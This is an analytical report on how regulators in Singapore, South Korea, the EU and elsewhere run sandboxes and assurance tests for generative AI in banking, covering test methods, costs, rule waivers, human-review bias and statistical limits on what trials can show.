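The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates technology and media, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 with its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. They matched 17 organisations that use generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The participants came from ten industries and from Singapore and eight other places, according to the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*.

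The ground rules gave the tests some independence and realism. An organisation that had neither built nor deployed the application had to test it. The application had to be in use or intended for release, which excluded proofs of concept, and the tester had to examine the whole application as well as the underlying model. But the AI Verify Foundation restricted the pilot to technical testing and excluded compliance with procedures. Twelve of the 17 applications had a human in the loop, so the pilot did not test whether people actually check the output, which is an important part of how most of these systems work.

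### Standard Chartered's emails to wealthy clients

Standard Chartered submitted a tool that drafts personalised emails for relationship managers, the employees who look after wealthy clients. It combines a client's data and preferences with investment recommendations from an algorithm and the bank's view of the markets. The relationship manager receives the draft for review. The AI Verify Foundation's *StanChart X PwC Solutions* (2025) describes how the consultancy PwC tested the tool.

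The bank first gave PwC 20 synthetic client profiles, with two draft emails for each, and the instructions that the tool follows. The two firms then created more profiles, including unusual but plausible ones. The bank ran the tool and passed the drafts to PwC, which tested them in three ways:

1. A language model compared each draft with the client's data and the market view, looking for contradictions and invented claims.
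2. PwC turned the tool's instructions into a checklist, and a model judged how many requirements each draft met. One was to avoid words that promise a return.
3. PwC compared several drafts for the same client to see how consistent they were.

Human experts then scored some of the drafts by the same criteria, so that PwC could compare their verdicts with the model's.

The checklist is an efficient way to test whether the tool follows its instructions, but it can't show that the instructions are inadequate. If the instructions don't require the email to mention a fund's fees, a draft that omits the fees can still meet every requirement. An expert who read the emails without the checklist might notice the omission.

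The consistency test used cosine similarity, which compares embeddings like those in Hong Kong's bias trial. For two drafts with the embeddings, or vectors, a and b:

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, and the bottom adjusts for the vectors' lengths. The score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows. Ten drafts that all recommend the same unsuitable fund would score close to 1, so the measure doesn't show whether the advice is right. Like the measures in the Hong Kong trial, it can also miss a changed figure.

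PwC and the bank concentrated on accuracy, writing quality and compliance with internal policies. The pilot's list of risks had a separate category for breaches of industry regulation, such as mis-selling financial products, but this was not one of the firms' main areas. The test for promises of a return covers part of that risk. The larger question of whether the recommended investment suits the client depends on the algorithm that supplies the recommendation as well as on the email.

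PwC reported that the tests gave valuable insights into the tool's "strengths and ambiguities", but the findings are confidential. The tool was still in an internal pilot, and PwC could test only the features that already worked.

### UOB's chatbot for staff

UOB's chatbot answers employees' questions about companies, using public documents such as sustainability reports and financial statements. It uses retrieval-augmented generation and is built on Meta's Llama 3.1 model. Selected employees choose a question from a library and correct the chatbot's answer before using it. PwC tested this tool too, as the AI Verify Foundation's *Internal GenAI Chatbot* (2025) describes.

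PwC used documents from ten companies and wrote the correct answers, which the bank reviewed. Some questions were yes-or-no or multiple-choice, so simple software could score them. To measure stability, PwC planned to ask the same question several times and calculate the share of answers that agreed with the majority. If the chatbot answers "yes" nine times out of ten, its stability is 90%, even if the correct answer is "no". PwC therefore described an alternative measure, the share of answers that stay correct.

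For questions that required reasoning, PwC had a language model split each answer into claims. Software then searched the company's report for passages relevant to each claim. If a passage contradicted the claim, the judge recorded a contradiction, and if the search found nothing relevant, the claim counted as a hallucination.

Suppose the chatbot writes that a company "cut its emissions by 12% and will close its last coal plant in 2030". The method checks the cut and the closure separately, so it can catch an invented closure even when the emissions figure is correct. But the method depends on its search. If the closure date is in a table that the software can't read, a true claim looks like a hallucination.

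Confidentiality limited the test more seriously, because UOB did not give PwC the exact questions its staff use or the answers its experts had approved. The test also ran in a separate environment because the bank worried about slowing down other systems. PwC therefore regarded the results as only a proxy for the chatbot's performance in real use.

PwC considered testing for bias but rated the risk as low to medium, partly because employees review the answers. That rating is defensible for a tool that summarises public documents. But a bank that assumes its staff will catch a problem may never measure how common the problem is or how often staff catch it. UOB could have planted 50 slanted or incorrect answers among normal ones and counted how many its employees corrected.

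### Two suppliers to financial firms

Technology suppliers also took part in the pilot. Tookitaki submitted FinMate, its anti-money-laundering assistant, for testing by the Singapore firm Resaro. FinMate writes case narratives and has a chatbot that answers investigators' questions. According to the AI Verify Foundation, the chatbot chooses which analytical tools to run on the firm's internal data.

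This creates more ways to fail. If an investigator asks how much money a customer sent abroad in March, the chatbot might choose the wrong tool, give the right tool the wrong dates, or misread a correct result. A tester who sees only a wrong total can't tell which of these happened. In its main report, the foundation recommends testing the intermediate steps as well as the final output, and calls this necessary for agents.

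Unique, a Swiss company that sells AI assistants to financial firms, worked with the testing firm QuantPi. In its *AI Verify Foundation*, Unique says the results showed where the quality of document retrieval affected the quality of answers, and helped it adjust its search and prompts. This is a participant's own account, but it includes a change made because of the test.

### The cost of good test data

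The two bank tests took about 600 hours each, mostly on PwC's side.

| | Standard Chartered | UOB |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's time | About 100 hours, 5 people | About 80 hours, 3 people |
| PwC's time | About 520 hours, 5 people | About 520 hours, 10 people |
| Cost of using language models | A few hundred dollars | Immaterial |
| Published scores | None | None |

Six hundred hours is 15 weeks of work for one person at 40 hours a week. Later tests of the same tool should take less time because the bank can reuse the data and software. But a bank with 30 AI tools would find it hard to run a first test this long on each of them.

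Much of the work went into test data. The foundation's main report concludes that no one has the right data ready. Participants rarely used standard test sets, except to check customer-facing applications for harmful content. Standard Chartered's case shows why, because the investments in a realistic profile of a wealthy client have to match the person's age, income and attitude to risk, and inventing hundreds of such profiles takes someone who knows the business.

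The UOB test also gave up some realism for independence. PwC was independent of the bank but had to use imitations of the real questions, which UOB's own staff could have used. A supervisor could help by setting standard terms under which an approved tester may see confidential material. Standard terms could also save time, because the Standard Chartered test began only after lengthy contracting and internal risk reviews.

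Human review and model judges were the most common ways to score results. The foundation considers model judges necessary because people can't read everything, but because these judges make errors, it wants human experts to calibrate them. Calibration requires more than a high rate of agreement. If 95 of 100 emails contain no promise of a return, a judge that approves all 100 agrees with the experts 95% of the time but catches none of the five bad ones. The experts therefore need to review enough bad emails to measure how many the judge catches, and a bank may have to write some on purpose.

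### From pilot to permanent programme

The pilot became the Global AI Assurance Sandbox on 7 July 2025, according to the OECD. The new programme has no fixed cohorts, so firms can join when they are ready, and it also accepts AI agents. The foundation connects firms with testers. Although the programme is called a sandbox, it does not put products under a financial supervisor's control.

Participants start with IMDA's Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines on testing for four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to malicious prompts. The AI Verify Foundation also suggests considering other risks where relevant, including a lack of human oversight or of ways for people to seek redress. If firms choose to test for these additional risks, that could fill the gap the pilot left.

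Pilot participants asked for common standards and for accreditation of testers. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, they said that two testers who examine the same system should reach the same result. At present, testers might disagree because they count errors differently. For example, a chatbot could have an error rate of 8% if a tester counts every unsupported claim as a hallucination, but 2% if a tester counts only the claims that matter to a customer. Singapore has since proposed an international standard for testing generative AI, which Rajah & Tann expects to make results easier to reproduce and compare.

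### Participants choose what to report

Singapore's publications explain methods better than Hong Kong's. A bank that wanted to test its own email tool could follow PwC's steps, estimate the hours needed and avoid some of the same difficulties. The HKMA published more scores, but often without enough detail to interpret them. Singapore's outside testers had less reason than the banks to want a good result, although a testing firm that hopes for more work may hesitate to embarrass a client.

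The foundation published a case study for each of the pilot's 17 applications, so a firm with bad results could not drop out of the record. But the firms chose which application to submit, helped decide which risks to test, and could keep the findings confidential. MindForge has the same problem, because a member can present its best-run project and leave out the one that went wrong. A supervisor that selects the projects and sees every result can at least correct for selective reporting in private.

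The foundation could give the public some of that information without exposing any firm. It could record each test's main questions before the test begins, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Later, it could publish how many financial applications in total had a serious fault and how many firms fixed the fault before release.

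## South Korea, the European Union, the United States and India: which rules a sandbox may relax

In Singapore, outside testers could examine a bank's AI without anyone suspending a rule. In South Korea, financial firms could not connect their internal systems to most generative models until the regulator exempted the firms. The European Union's AI Act leaves its rules in place but protects firms in its sandboxes from fines.

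### South Korea's network separation

In 2013 a cyberattack paralysed the computers of several Korean banks and broadcasters. Regulators responded by requiring financial firms to keep their internal networks separate from the internet (Park, *Fighting AI with AI*, 2026). The rule is in Article 15 of the Electronic Financial Supervisory Regulations, according to Chambers' legal guide *Fintech 2026* (2026).

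In its simplest form, network separation means an employee uses one computer for customer accounts and another for the internet. If the employee opens an infected email, the attacker reaches the internet computer but has no direct route to the accounts.

The rule also kept out most generative AI, because the leading models run on their suppliers' servers and banks reach them over the internet. If a saver asked about a fixed deposit, a chatbot would have to send the question, and perhaps some account details, outside the internal network and receive a reply. A bank could instead run an openly available model on its own computers, but it would need the hardware and would give up the strongest commercial models.

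*FSC Introduces Roadmap to Make Improvements to Network Separation in Financial Industry* (2024) set out a plan by the Financial Services Commission (FSC), Korea's main financial regulator. The FSC would use its existing financial sandbox to exempt firms that wanted to use generative AI from network separation rules, provided they first prepared enough security measures. The Financial Supervisory Service and the Financial Security Institute, a specialist security body, would inspect and advise the applicants.

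The FSC decides case by case, considering the purpose of the service, the data involved and the security standards, according to Choi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Fintech 2026*. It may also require extra security measures and particular contract terms with overseas AI suppliers. The exemptions let firms process pseudonymised credit information, in which codes replace names and other direct identifiers. A person's age, employer and debts may still be enough to identify them. Customers can also undo the protection by typing their own name into a chatbot, so the bank needs software that removes such details before the message leaves its network.

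### Many approvals, fewer launches

Seventy-four firms applied for exemptions for 141 services over two weeks in September 2024. The FSC approved the first ten services, from nine firms, that November, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Services Commission Designates First Innovative Service Based on Generative AI*. They included financial consultations in everyday language, conversational services for currency exchange and asset management, and analysis of people's insurance cover. Many were for customers, unlike most of Hong Kong's first trials.

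By April 2026 the FSC had approved 169 generative AI services, and firms had launched 45 of them (The Asia Business Daily, *AI Financial Service Launches Accelerated*, 2026). In October it approved 21 more, from Kakao Pay and 13 other companies (도, *금융위, 중고거래 카드결제·공동대출 등 혁신금융 24건 신규 지정*, 2026). At this scale, a sandbox is closer to a licensing system than to a series of experiments. Hong Kong's first two cohorts had 42 use cases in total.

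Only 27% of the approved services had reached the market by April. Some firms had probably received approval too recently to launch, and others may have found their service too expensive or not good enough, but the figure does not separate these cases.

The sandbox as a whole has a higher launch rate than its generative AI services. From 2019 to April 2026, the FSC approved 1,059 services of all kinds and 436 of them, or 41%, reached the market, according to *핀테크 우수 사업자에 인허가 패스트트랙 적용* (임, 2026). Many of those services had years longer to launch, so the comparison does not show that generative AI fails more often. Fintech companies' share fell from 56% in 2019 to 7% in 2025, and established firms now dominate the programme. The FSC plans to give successful fintech companies a faster route to a full licence.

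### Security checks and the quality of answers

The conditions for an exemption mainly concern security, because network separation is a security rule. A chatbot can meet these conditions and still quote the wrong penalty. In its announcements, the FSC reports the number of approvals and launches, but not error rates, complaints or customer losses.

The gap matters most when a supplier updates its model. Until April 2026, even a minor change of model meant that a firm had to go through the approval process again. Now the firm checks the effect on security and submits a written confirmation, which the Financial Security Institute sorts into one of three levels:

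- If the impact is minor, the firm can launch the new version immediately.
- If it is moderate, the firm must submit its own security measures, and the institute evaluates them before the launch.
- If it is significant, the firm goes through the old procedure.

This is a sensible way to handle frequent updates, and a firm that can install a safer version quickly may protect its customers better. But an update with a minor effect on security can still greatly change the model's answers. Suppose a new version is more concise and stops mentioning that early withdrawal also forfeits a bonus. The security impact is minor because no data has leaked and no new connection has opened, but savers lose money. The bank would have to catch this with its own tests.

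The Financial Security Institute has since developed a broader evaluation with ten criteria, covering hallucinations and bias as well as security. It planned to test the method with financial firms in the second half of 2026 and start formal evaluations in 2027, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Financial Security Institute Develops Financial AI Safety Evaluation System* (2026). Running even a short version of the evaluation after each model change would close much of the gap.

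The Financial Services Commission (FSC) also revised its AI guidelines in June 2026. *FSC Holds Meeting on AX with Financial Companies* (2026) lists seven principles, including that firms should put consumers' interests first and, for now, use AI only as an aid under human supervision. Firms apply the guidelines at their own discretion, but separate legal duties cover high-impact AI.

### Replacing an adviser with a video

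The Korean sandbox can also relax rules that protect customers more directly. In October 2026, the FSC let Mirae Asset Securities change how people sign up by phone for a type of managed investment account. Staff used to explain the product in person or on a video call. Under the exemption, customers watch a recorded video, and an AI chatbot and human advisers answer their questions, according to 도.

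A recording gives every customer the same explanation, and no salesperson can hurry through the risks. But an adviser on a call can notice that a customer looks confused. A chatbot has to wait for a question, and someone who wrongly believes the account guarantees their savings has no reason to ask about it.

The company could test this in a trial by giving some customers the video and others the call, then asking both groups how much they might lose, what the fees are and how to withdraw their money. If the video group understood the product as well as the call group, the FSC would have good grounds to change the rule for everyone. Faster sign-up alone would be a poor reason, because customers can sign up quickly without understanding the product.

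### From exemption to abolition

From September 2023, South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) used its sandbox to let 32 financial firms run 85 cloud-based software programs on their internal networks. In January 2026 it proposed a permanent exemption for such software, arguing that the sandbox had shown enough stability and produced enough cases. Under the conditions in the FSC's *Network Separation Rule to be Eased in Financial Industry* (2026), firms may not use the exemption to handle personal identification or credit information, the Financial Security Institute must screen the software first, and firms must review their controls every six months.

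The 85 programs show that the exemption is workable, but they are too few to rule out a rare disaster. The ban on personal data therefore matters because it limits the damage if one happens.

In 2026 South Korea's Financial Services Commission (FSC) opened a second route for AI used in cybersecurity. It was worried about attacks using advanced models such as Anthropic's Mythos, and wanted firms to use similar tools to find weaknesses in their own systems. Under the FSC's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector* (2026), selected firms receive a one-year no-action letter, which is a promise not to penalise them for breaching the network separation rules. The letter covers only the systems in the firm's application and requires substitute controls, such as using only cloud services with a recognised security certificate.

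The first round was for about ten large companies. For the second, the Financial Services Commission lowered the size requirements and planned to choose 15 of 75 eligible firms, according to its *Temporary Easing of Network Separation Rule Available for More Financial Companies* (2026). Participants must report their findings to the government, which uses the reports to write guidance for the whole industry. It could be useful to require the same of firms with a customer chatbot.

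One result from the first round is public. 도 (2026), in *금융권 AI 보안 문턱 낮춘다…망분리 완화 대상 75곳으로 확대*, reports that AI models analysed millions of lines of code within hours and consistently found weaknesses, whatever the skill of the staff using them. This is good evidence that the tools are fast, but to judge their accuracy we would also need to know how many of the reported weaknesses were real and how many real ones the models missed. The result is not evidence about whether a chatbot gives customers good advice.

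The FSC now wants to phase out network separation and replace it with an AI-based security framework. A task force is due to produce a plan by the first quarter of 2027, and better-prepared firms may move first. The timing is awkward because 37 financial companies reported 40 security incidents between 30 September and early November 2026, exposing more than 473,000 records, according to Park.

Both sides can cite these incidents. Financial firms say separation keeps them from the advanced tools they need to detect attacks. Hwang Suk-jin, a professor at Dongguk University, warns that every new outside connection gives hackers another opportunity, and suggests different levels of separation for different systems. The totals can't settle the argument because they don't show whether the affected systems had exemptions. Comparing exempt and non-exempt firms would help, but the comparison would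 have to account for size, since the FSC chose large and well-prepared firms first.

Hwang's suggestion seems better than keeping or abolishing the rule everywhere. A chatbot that explains a bank's public terms needs no access to the system that moves money, so the bank could connect the chatbot to the internet and keep that system separate. On 1 December 2026 the FSC confirmed that it would seek to lift the rule only for firms with strong security. *금융권 AI 전환 속도 낸다⋯망분리·데이터 규제 손질* (도, 2026) reports that the FSC also plans to clarify who is liable when AI causes a financial accident.

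### The European Union's protection from fines

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risks. Legislators amended it in 2026, and it will take full effect in 2028, according to *AI Act* (2025), a European Parliament timeline that the parliament's researchers have since updated. Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly with others. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), confirms that the amendments moved the deadline from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline, according to the law firm Cooley.

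In an AI Act sandbox, a firm and the national authority agree on a plan for developing and testing a system for a limited time. The authority gives guidance on the Act's requirements and supervises the work. At the end it writes an exit report, which the firm can use to help show that its system complies with the Act. The authority can suspend the test if it finds a significant risk that the firm can't reduce effectively.

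Firms that keep to the plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith receive no administrative fines for breaching the Act. This matters to lenders because the Act treats most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. For a large firm, the fine for breaking the rules on such systems can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Suppose a lender tests a credit model that wrongly rejects 200 self-employed applicants because their income varies from month to month. If the lender followed the plan and the guidance, the authority can't fine it under the Act. But the lender remains liable under ordinary EU and national law for damage to other people. An applicant whose house purchase fell through could seek compensation, although it might be hard to prove that the rejection caused the loss.

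Protection from fines under other laws is narrower and applies only if the authority responsible for the other law actively took part in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. If the credit model also breached data protection rules, for example, the lender would be safe from a fine for that breach only if the data protection authority had been involved in this way. A bank therefore has a strong reason to involve all the relevant authorities from the start.

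The Act generally makes financial supervisors responsible for overseeing high-risk AI that regulated firms use to provide financial services, and they must be involved in a sandbox when a system falls within their remit. Their involvement helps because a specialist in AI law may not notice that a repayment plan is unaffordable. The 2026 amendments gave the EU's AI Office a clearer role in supervising some systems built on general-purpose models, but national authorities keep their authority over financial institutions in certain circumstances, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*.

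Protection from fines matters less for many of the uses banks have tested elsewhere. The EU AI Act does not class a chatbot that explains account terms as high-risk merely because a bank runs it, and it exempts fraud detection from the high-risk category for credit assessment. A bank testing either one has fewer duties under the Act that it could be fined for breaching, though it may still value the sandbox's guidance.

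The sandboxes can include tests in real-world conditions, but the Act generally requires participants' informed consent. The firm must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A lender can reverse a wrong refusal in its records, but the applicant may already have taken a more expensive loan elsewhere. A person should therefore review refusals before applicants receive them.

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission proposed a non-binding Council recommendation to make sandboxes in general more consistent. Divissenko (2026), in *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, sees the proposal as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. That depends on authorities recording which rules caused trouble and why, because if a sandbox only helps individual firms, the next firm will face the same obstacle.

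### When a waiver is justified

Proposals made in the United States and India in 2025 differ widely in what a sandbox would offer firms. The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, called for AI innovation labs at the federal financial regulators. A firm could ask a regulator to waive or modify a rule for a test if it offered another way to achieve the rule's purpose. In August, a Reserve Bank of India committee recommended an AI sandbox that would mainly give firms a secure place to develop and test models, which is closer to Hong Kong's approach.

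Supporters of waivers argue that old rules can block products that would serve customers better, and that regulators learn more from a controlled test than from a ban. Korea is a good example, since its network separation rules kept out tools that could help a bank find its own weaknesses. Consumer advocates usually object that the firm gets most of the benefit while customers, who may not know about the test, bear much of the risk.

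Network separation rules prescribe one method of protecting data, so a regulator could relax them in a sandbox after checking that another method works as well. Waiving a rule that requires lenders to give refused borrowers the reasons would do more harm, because those reasons are how a borrower finds out that the lender used, for example, the wrong income. Without them, the borrower would lose the chance to correct the mistake and the lender would lose a way of discovering it, which would make the test look safer than it was.

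UK law deals with part of this problem by allowing waivers only for rules that are unduly burdensome or fail to achieve their purpose. A regulator could also bar any waiver that removes a customer's right to an explanation, to complain or to receive compensation.

The table compares the two systems that are already law.

| | South Korea | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Rule relief | Exemption from network separation on security conditions; other financial rules case by case | No fines under the AI Act for firms that follow the plan and guidance in good faith |
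| Customer exposure | Firms can launch approved services to the public | Possible in real-world tests, generally with informed consent |
| Liability | Firms must compensate customers unless they show they were not at fault; the FSC plans clearer rules for AI | Firms remain liable for damage under EU and national law |
| Publication | The FSC announces approvals; firms in the security trials report findings to the government | Authorities publish annual reports or summaries; exit reports become public only if the firm and the authority agree |

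## Which oversight and consumer protection failures the trials found, and which they could not

Nearly all the failures made public from supervised trials are model errors, such as weaker answers in one language or invented details in extracted data. Regulators know about the other problems mostly from firms' replies to consultations and from ordinary supervision. This is partly because of how banks ran the trials. A bank that puts prepared questions to a model will find wrong answers, but it won't learn whether its staff would have caught them or what a customer would have done next.

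| Problem | Public evidence so far | A trial that can detect it | A trial that can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model errors | Measurements in Hong Kong | Any test with known correct answers | One that scores only wording or user ratings |
| Weak human review | No measurement from any programme | Planted errors, with the real reviewers | A test of the model alone |
| Unfair or unsuitable treatment | A Hong Kong bias test without published scores | A live test that follows customers afterwards | A test on invented customers, except for unequal answers |
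| Unclear accountability | Firms' opinions in the UK | A drill in which staff must notice a fault and stop the system | Any purely technical test |
| Dependence on suppliers | Firms' opinions and discussions with the FCA | Switching the model off, or comparing several firms | One bank's test of one model |

Ordinary supervision also reaches far more firms. Lawyers say the FCA has found failings in how more than 200 financial companies use AI, according to Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings*, whereas about 15 firms have joined the FCA's live testing. A supervisor can examine firms that would never apply to a sandbox, but often does so after customers have started using the product.

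### Errors that clean data can hide

Tests on prepared data are good at finding model errors if the data are as messy as real-world data. The Hong Kong banks cleaned theirs thoroughly. The HKMA describes banks removing special characters, replacing synonyms with one standard term and converting all amounts to Hong Kong dollars. The banks typically set aside part of the same dataset for the final test.

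A test on such data can't show whether a model confuses US$5,000 with HK$5,000, although the first is worth almost eight times as much. Similarly, if a bank protects privacy by replacing every account number with a random code, it can't find out whether the model mixes up two customers with similar numbers. If the finished product cleans its data in the same way, the bank has to test the cleaning software too. It could do this after the sandbox by running a few hundred unaltered documents through the whole system on its own secure computers.

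### How people review AI output

Most programmes rely on people to catch the errors that testing misses, but none has published how often these people catch a wrong answer.

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI models that look for security flaws in software, summarises research on this bias in people and distinguishes two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, as when a loan officer accepts an inflated revenue figure. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem that the machine did not flag, such as a lawsuit against the applicant.

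The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion from an AI system if correcting it took extra work, or if they had a favourable view of AI. A bank can easily create the same conditions. If an investigator can approve a draft with one click but has to open three systems and write a justification to reject it, more mistakes will probably get through.

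A bank that tested a model without its staff would miss how the model's output affects their decisions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which even experts, in this case dermatologists, became less accurate when they saw a wrong answer from an AI. It also describes an experiment in which a model's score did not improve people's decisions and sometimes widened the racial disparity in them, because participants anchored on the score.

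Warning people may not be enough. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of people judging the output of an AI that was usually but not always right, and concludes that giving them useful help is difficult. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2022 review of about 60 studies, which found that users tend to adopt AI advice without checking it properly.

Reviewers' habits also change over time. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that judges in Kentucky adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back toward their earlier habits. Bank staff might instead come to rely on a tool more, checking every figure in March but hardly any by December, after seeing hundreds of correct drafts. A trial that ended in June would then overestimate how carefully they review drafts later in the year.

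The participants in these experiments were not bank employees doing their normal work, so a bank can't simply apply the results to its own staff. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that automation bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for their decisions. Each bank therefore has to measure automation bias among its own reviewers.

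According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance on AI, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. When a chatbot cites the clause on early withdrawal, for example, a reader can check the penalty in seconds. Readers can also easily check the figures in the step-by-step reasoning from Hong Kong's loan trial, but not anything the reasoning leaves out.

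Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer also reduces over-reliance. An investigator could list the suspicious accounts in a case before opening the AI's draft report. This takes time, so the bank would lose some of the savings that made the tool attractive.

### Approval rates and user ratings

An approval rate measures how often reviewers accept a model's output, not how often they are right to accept it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 reports, 50 of them wrong. One reviewer rejects 40 of the wrong reports and 10 good ones. Another rejects 50 reports at random and catches two or three of the wrong ones. Both approve 95% of the reports, but the first lets through 10 wrong ones and the second about 47. A rising approval rate is also ambiguous, because the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading the reports.

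User ratings have a similar weakness. The Hong Kong bank that showed AI-made market commentary videos to volunteer customers asked them to rate smoothness, naturalness and overall satisfaction. A video could score full marks on all three and still misstate the direction of interest rates.

Fluent text may make people overrate their understanding. *Trusting the Tool* cites recent research on office work in which fluent AI help left people feeling they understood a subject well when they had learned the least. To check understanding under the Consumer Duty, a bank would do better to ask savers to calculate the withdrawal penalty than to ask whether the explanation was clear.

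### Planting known errors

The direct way to test reviewers is to plant errors in the material they check and count how many they catch. Airports do this with baggage screeners by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of ordinary bags.

For suspicious transaction reports, an expert would change a figure in some drafts and delete an important fact from others. The reviewers would know about the test but not which drafts it affected, and software would stop every altered draft from leaving the bank. The expert should alter only a few drafts in every hundred. If one in four had a planted error, reviewers would soon become more alert than in normal work.

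Suppose the bank plants 60 errors over three months and its staff catch 45. The catch rate is 75%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be from 63% to 84%. The breakdown by type of error may be more useful than the total. If the staff caught 28 of 30 wrong figures but only 17 of 30 missing facts, they are probably checking the numbers in the draft without rereading the case file.

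The bank can also estimate how many errors get past both the model and the staff. If 4% of drafts are wrong and reviewers catch three-quarters of them, about 100 of every 10,000 drafts will leave the bank with errors. Real errors may be harder to spot than planted ones, so a second expert should reread a random sample of approved reports.

A test of reviewers should count false alarms as well as missed errors, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI models that were checking compliance tasks. Elaborate records of how the work was done led some of the models to confidently reject correct work, but did not make them miss errors. A test that counted only missed errors would not have revealed these false alarms. Human reviewers may react differently to such records, but a bank would need both counts to find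 out.

Reviewers also need to be free to object. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends making clear that they may overrule the system, training them on cases where it is known to be wrong, and ensuring that productivity targets don't penalise them for overruling it. The last point is relevant to the time savings that Hong Kong's banks reported, because an investigator who checks every transfer will look slow if a bank turns such a saving into a quota.

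The FCA ran two pilots of its own on generative AI for consumers and concluded that checking the outputs takes both human judgement and automated tools, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *AI regulation in financial services FCA developments and emerging enforcement risks* (2025). A bank can test its staff and its software separately on the same planted errors to see whether they miss the same ones, in which case having two checks adds little.

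### Unfair and unsuitable treatment

A test on invented customers can find unequal answers only between groups the tester thought to compare. The Hong Kong bank that tested for bias used five attributes and decided in advance which groups within each had historically received better treatment. A chatbot could pass that test and still give worse answers to people who write short, ungrammatical messages.

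Unsuitable treatment is harder to detect because the answer may be accurate, polite and the same for everyone. If a chatbot correctly explains a five-year bond to someone who needs the money for an operation in June, a tester reading the conversation may see nothing wrong. The harm appears when the customer has to sell early at a loss. A live test can detect this harm if it lasts long enough and the firm tracks what customers do.

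The people who stood in for customers in Hong Kong were probably less vulnerable than average. Some were bank employees playing clients. The volunteers who rated the videos came from a customer panel, whose members are likely to be comfortable with the bank's technology. Linklaters notes that the FCA has seen vulnerable customers benefit from more tailored responses, a benefit that a standard automated reply could take away.

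Live tests can leave out vulnerable customers. A lender may send anyone who mentions an illness or a bereavement straight to its staff. That protects them during the trial, but the lender has no evidence that the chatbot is safe for them. It should keep sending them to staff after launch until it has tested the chatbot for them separately. It should also check how many of these customers it failed to recognise, since they were in the trial without that protection.

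### Accountability and suppliers

In November 2026 the UK's FCA reminded firms using AI agents that their obligations remain with the business and its senior managers, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). It is less clear who in a firm should notice a fault and who may switch the system off. Respondents to the consultation on live testing told the FCA there was no agreed framework for oversight, including the role of the human in the loop. They added that risk committees understand privacy and security, but that model accuracy is less well defined.

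A bank could test this with a drill. On a Friday evening, it would load an outdated fee table into a copy of the chatbot, have employees play the customers, and record how long it took for someone to notice the error and stop the chatbot. If three people each assumed that another was responsible, the delay would reveal the confusion.

Unclear accountability can go unnoticed in a sandbox because a project team watches the system every day and knows whom to call at the regulator. That team may move on after launch, so the bank should run the drill with the people who will look after the chatbot then.

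Dependence on suppliers is also hard to assess from a single trial. The Hong Kong banks ran their trials on shared computers at Cyberport, so they could not see how they would cope if a commercial supplier's service failed. The HKMA could have learned more by checking whether banks with the same technology partner made the same errors, but its report contains no such comparison.

Respondents in the UK were concerned about small AI suppliers as well as large ones, because small companies' governance and resilience may not meet a bank's standards. A bank that replaces a dominant supplier with a start-up may therefore reduce its reliance on large suppliers but expose itself to weaker governance and resilience.

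### The rule of three

Even a well-designed trial can miss rare failures. As with the lender that saw no harm among 3,000 customers, a run of n independent, representative tests without a failure still leaves a possible failure rate of up to about 3/n. At 95% confidence, this limit is the rate p at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

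The last step works because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

If a bank tests a chatbot on 500 questions and finds no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/500, or 0.6%. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but if it were above 0.6%, the bank would get 500 clean answers in a row less than one time in 20. At a rate of 0.6%, the chatbot would fail 6,000 times in a million conversations. To lower the limit to 1 in 10,000, the bank would need about 30,000 clean answers, and even then there could be 100 failures in a million conversations. If the bank finds one failure in its 500 tests, the limit rises from 0.6% to about 0.95%.

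The rule depends on three conditions that trials often fail to meet:

- **The tests are independent.** If a bank writes 100 questions and phrases each in five ways, a model that misreads the table of fees may fail all five versions of a question together. In the worst case the bank has only 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3%.
- **The tests represent real use.** If 1 in 50 conversations involves a customer in distress and the test includes none, the bank has learned nothing about 20,000 of every million conversations.
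- **The scorer recognises every failure.** If reviewers notice only half of the failures, the limit doubles to 6/n, or 1.2% for 500 answers. The bank can get the catch rate for this correction by planting errors.

The rule also shows that a small bias test can prove little. Even if the Hong Kong bank had found no age bias in 100 test results, up to 3% of the chatbot's replies could still be biased by age.

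### Who takes part and what they publish

Firms in a trial are often better prepared than the firms that later buy the same technology. The FCA aims live testing at firms that are further along in developing AI. A small lender with no AI specialists could buy a chatbot that one of these firms had tested and make mistakes that the testing firm's team would have avoided.

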